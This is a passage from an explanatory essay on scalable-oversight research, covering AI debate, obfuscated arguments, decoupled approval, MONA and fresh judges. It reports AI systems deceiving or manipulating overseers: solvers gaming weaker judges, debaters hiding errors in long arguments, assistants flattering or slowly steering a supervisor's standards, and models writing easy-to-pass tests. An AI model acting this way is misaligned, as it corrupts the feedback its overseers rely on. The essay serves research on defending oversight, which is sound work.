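Debate should be more useful to her because the assistant has access to the file. Carro and colleagues write that in earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but did not consistently help when everyone had the same information.

People can't judge every exchange in a large training run, so developers may use AI judges. The evidence on whether debate makes those judges more accurate is mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

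In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a model through debate. A Gemini model solved maths problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was right. Without a critic, the solver learned to get wrong answers past the judge, so its approval rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained much more reliable. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and didn't fall afterwards. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent.

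However, the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it learned to win nearly every exchange by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict the players.

### Style, order and side issues

A critic can answer a slanted frame with another, such as "10 per cent failed" in reply to "90 per cent passed", but the original frame may still have an effect. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read two AIs arguing over who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95 per cent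 confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), even though the other side could reply and the facts of the story were the same.

It isn't a pure test of framing, because the wordier speeches also contained an extra supporting reason. The researchers kept only the debates in which the rewriting had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average rewrite would probably sway judges less.

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the order of the sides fixed within each, so differences between the stories may explain some of this large gap. Debaters can reduce order effects by writing their statements at the same time, and researchers can show different judges the two sides in different orders. Neither precaution affects when the debate takes place, and if the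 assistant decides when to raise the question, the critic can only ask for a delay.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes influence that a debater's opponent has no reason to resist. For example, a debater may prove that a bridge is unsafe using evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. Its opponent gains nothing by disputing the maintenance, because the debate is only about whether the bridge is safe. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater shifts each of its probability estimates by a small amount Δ over T rounds. These shifts hardly affect its chance of winning, but the information they convey about the side issue grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until there is no more to convey. The paper measures what the judge could infer, not whether she comes to believe something false.

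As a partial remedy, they let the critic challenge either a single estimate or the average error over a window of recent rounds. A window of a hundred rounds can expose a steady bias about a tenth the size of the smallest one that a check on a single round can detect, though the judge has to do more work to settle the challenge. For the supervisor, this would mean occasionally holding a debate about a year of briefings, because a critic that argues only about today's briefing has no reason to mention a slow drift.

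### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano found a more basic difficulty, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. In their debates about physics, a dishonest debater could often give a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could only say there must be a mistake somewhere.

They illustrate this with a very large number that is known to have prime factors, but they are extremely hard to find. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factors below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding the factors.

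The steering assistant might similarly support the filter with a simulation of a thousand steps, one of them wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find the error one time in a hundred, and otherwise the simulation will look like a correct one. Simple omission is easier to deal with, because a critic who knows about the lead can point it out.

One reply is to make the debaters write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates of this kind in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation. But the full argument may be enormous, and debate was appealing because the AIs could go straight to the disputed step.

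*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two AIs different jobs. Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob gives each claim a probability. To win, Alice must pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can find an error, Bob wins. The researchers prove that an honest Bob can, on average, defeat a dishonest Alice using computation comparable to hers. An earlier version had an error in its main theorem, which they have since corrected.

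In the simulation example, Bob might give each of the thousand steps a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 37 per cent. Alice can't point to a step where he is clearly mistaken, so her argument fails. A correct simulation would fail too if its conclusion depended on every step. The method accepts only stable arguments, whose conclusions still hold after small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. It suits a supervisor who can send a briefing back and ask for a more stable argument.

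The debate proofs treat human judgment as a source of answers that the debaters can consult but not change. The proofs therefore offer no protection if the supervisor's answers depend on how the debaters word a question, or on what she read last month.

### Scoring without the path through the supervisor

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes that designers label as delicate the parts of a situation an AI shouldn't control, such as its supervisor's state of mind or a person's preferences. They would then reward the AI only for the effects its actions have by routes that avoid those parts. The main result is that an AI trained this way has no incentive to control the delicate parts.

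Bob's AI earned 100 points over three rounds by converting him to conspiracy theories. If the designers instead score every round by the preferences he would have had without the AI's influence, converting him earns −300 over the three rounds and leaving him alone earns 30, so the AI leaves him alone. The same scoring would also lead Diana's trainer to leave her on the couch.

The method is harder to apply to briefings, because a briefing can help the supervisor only by changing her beliefs. If the designers removed every path through her beliefs, they would also remove the reward for informing her. They could instead label as delicate only her standards, such as how much evidence she demands and how far she trusts the assistant. The assistant would then gain nothing by making her easier to please over the year, but it could still gain from a slanted briefing today. The designers would also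 need a good model of how briefings change her standards.

### Rating an action that the AI didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to remove some of the incentive without such a model. At each step, the AI draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, then learns only from that rating.

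Suppose the supervisor would rate a plain briefing 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5. Receiving a flattering briefing also puts her in a good mood, which adds 0.3 to whatever she rates next. If the assistant currently sends each kind half the time, the average ratings are:

| Briefing | Ordinary training | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75 |
| Flattering | 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 | 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65 |

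In ordinary training, the extra approval that flattery causes goes to the flattering briefing, so the assistant learns to flatter. With decoupled approval, that extra approval goes equally to whichever briefing the assistant happens to ask about, so flattery has no advantage and the assistant learns to write plainly.

Uesato and colleagues proved that, on average, the method changes the policy exactly as it would if the feedback were uncorrupted. They also tested it in a 3D environment built for studying tampering, where standard learning algorithms tampered with their feedback. The decoupled algorithms didn't, and they still performed their task well.

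The proof assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount, but the researchers say that many realistic kinds of corruption don't work this way. Suppose flattery makes the supervisor fonder of flattery, so the 0.3 increase applies only when she rates a flattering briefing. The averages are then 0.60 for plain briefings and 0.65 for flattering ones, so the assistant still learns to flatter. Decoupling therefore works better when tampering changes her mood, which affects all her ratings, than when it changes her taste. It also doesn't prevent a slanted briefing that she would approve of in any mood, because she rates its description just as highly.

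### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, deals with plans that take several steps to produce a reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for later rewards, so training can favour spending a month making the overseer more lenient if that leads to easy approvals. MONA credits each action only with the overseer's immediate approval, not with any later reward. The overseer is supposed to look ahead and approve actions she expects to turn out well.

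In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, it didn't, because its choice of tests was no longer rewarded when the program later passed them.

MONA differs from training a recommender to maximise the next click. A click records what a user did after seeing an item, while approval under MONA is a forecast of the item's consequences. The assistant can therefore still make useful long-term plans, but only if the supervisor can recognise their steps as useful. It would have no reason to wait for a bad month before proposing a risky repair, or to build up her trust to use later. But it could still earn approval today by showing her a well-chosen set of favourable findings.

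The designers would also have to avoid restoring the incentive by accident. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments with short-sighted learners, the tuning process accidentally restored it.

### Influence without an incentive

A system can influence people without having an incentive to. Phi-3-mini, for example, could influence readers with its gloomy summaries of reviews. An assistant might open every briefing with good news only because the briefings in its training data did, and after a year the supervisor might expect good news.

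Removing the incentive to influence the overseer is still worthwhile, because training then no longer favors whatever influences her most. An accidental habit usually stays about as strong as it was, and designers who notice it can correct it without the next round of training producing a replacement. Noticing it requires measuring how her judgment changes. One way to act on those measurements is to penalize the AI for departing from safe preference shifts.

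### Judges who haven't read the earlier briefings

Designers can also train the assistant on ratings from people who have never read its earlier work. The assistant then gains no reward from influencing its regular supervisor, because her opinion no longer affects its training. This method doesn't require a model of her state of mind. It also works when the assistant changes her taste, which decoupled approval doesn't address.

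Designers could also compare the supervisor's ratings with the newcomers'. If she rates the filter much more favourably, either the briefings have changed her judgment or she knows something the newcomers don't, and somebody has to look at the file to find out which.

Newcomers lack knowledge of the case. Suppose the filter is useless, but a hundred steered briefings have left the supervisor at about 85,000 to 1 in its favour. A newcomer who reads only the latest briefing will be misled very little, but she will also learn very little. If she draws 20 findings at random from the laboratory's file, she will be at about 5 to 1 for the truth on average, and will lean the wrong way about one time in eight. She would have to read a hundred findings to reach 3,300 to 1, the same odds as a supervisor who has read a hundred honest briefings, and the designers would need another newcomer soon afterwards.

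Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and a language model did better together than apart. They found that people had probably helped by knowing things the model didn't. A newcomer who has to learn everything from the assistant can't contribute this way.

Ideally, newcomers should also not know which answer the assistant favours. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people read a model's answers and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. An assistant can also influence people who have never read its briefings, through files it helped to write or colleagues who repeat its phrases. Designers would therefore have to keep some original records apart from its work.

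Even a newcomer without this exposure can be misled by her briefing, just as a model trained on approval misled the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study. She therefore still needs a critic to tell her what the briefing left out, and enough time with the file to check the critic's claims.
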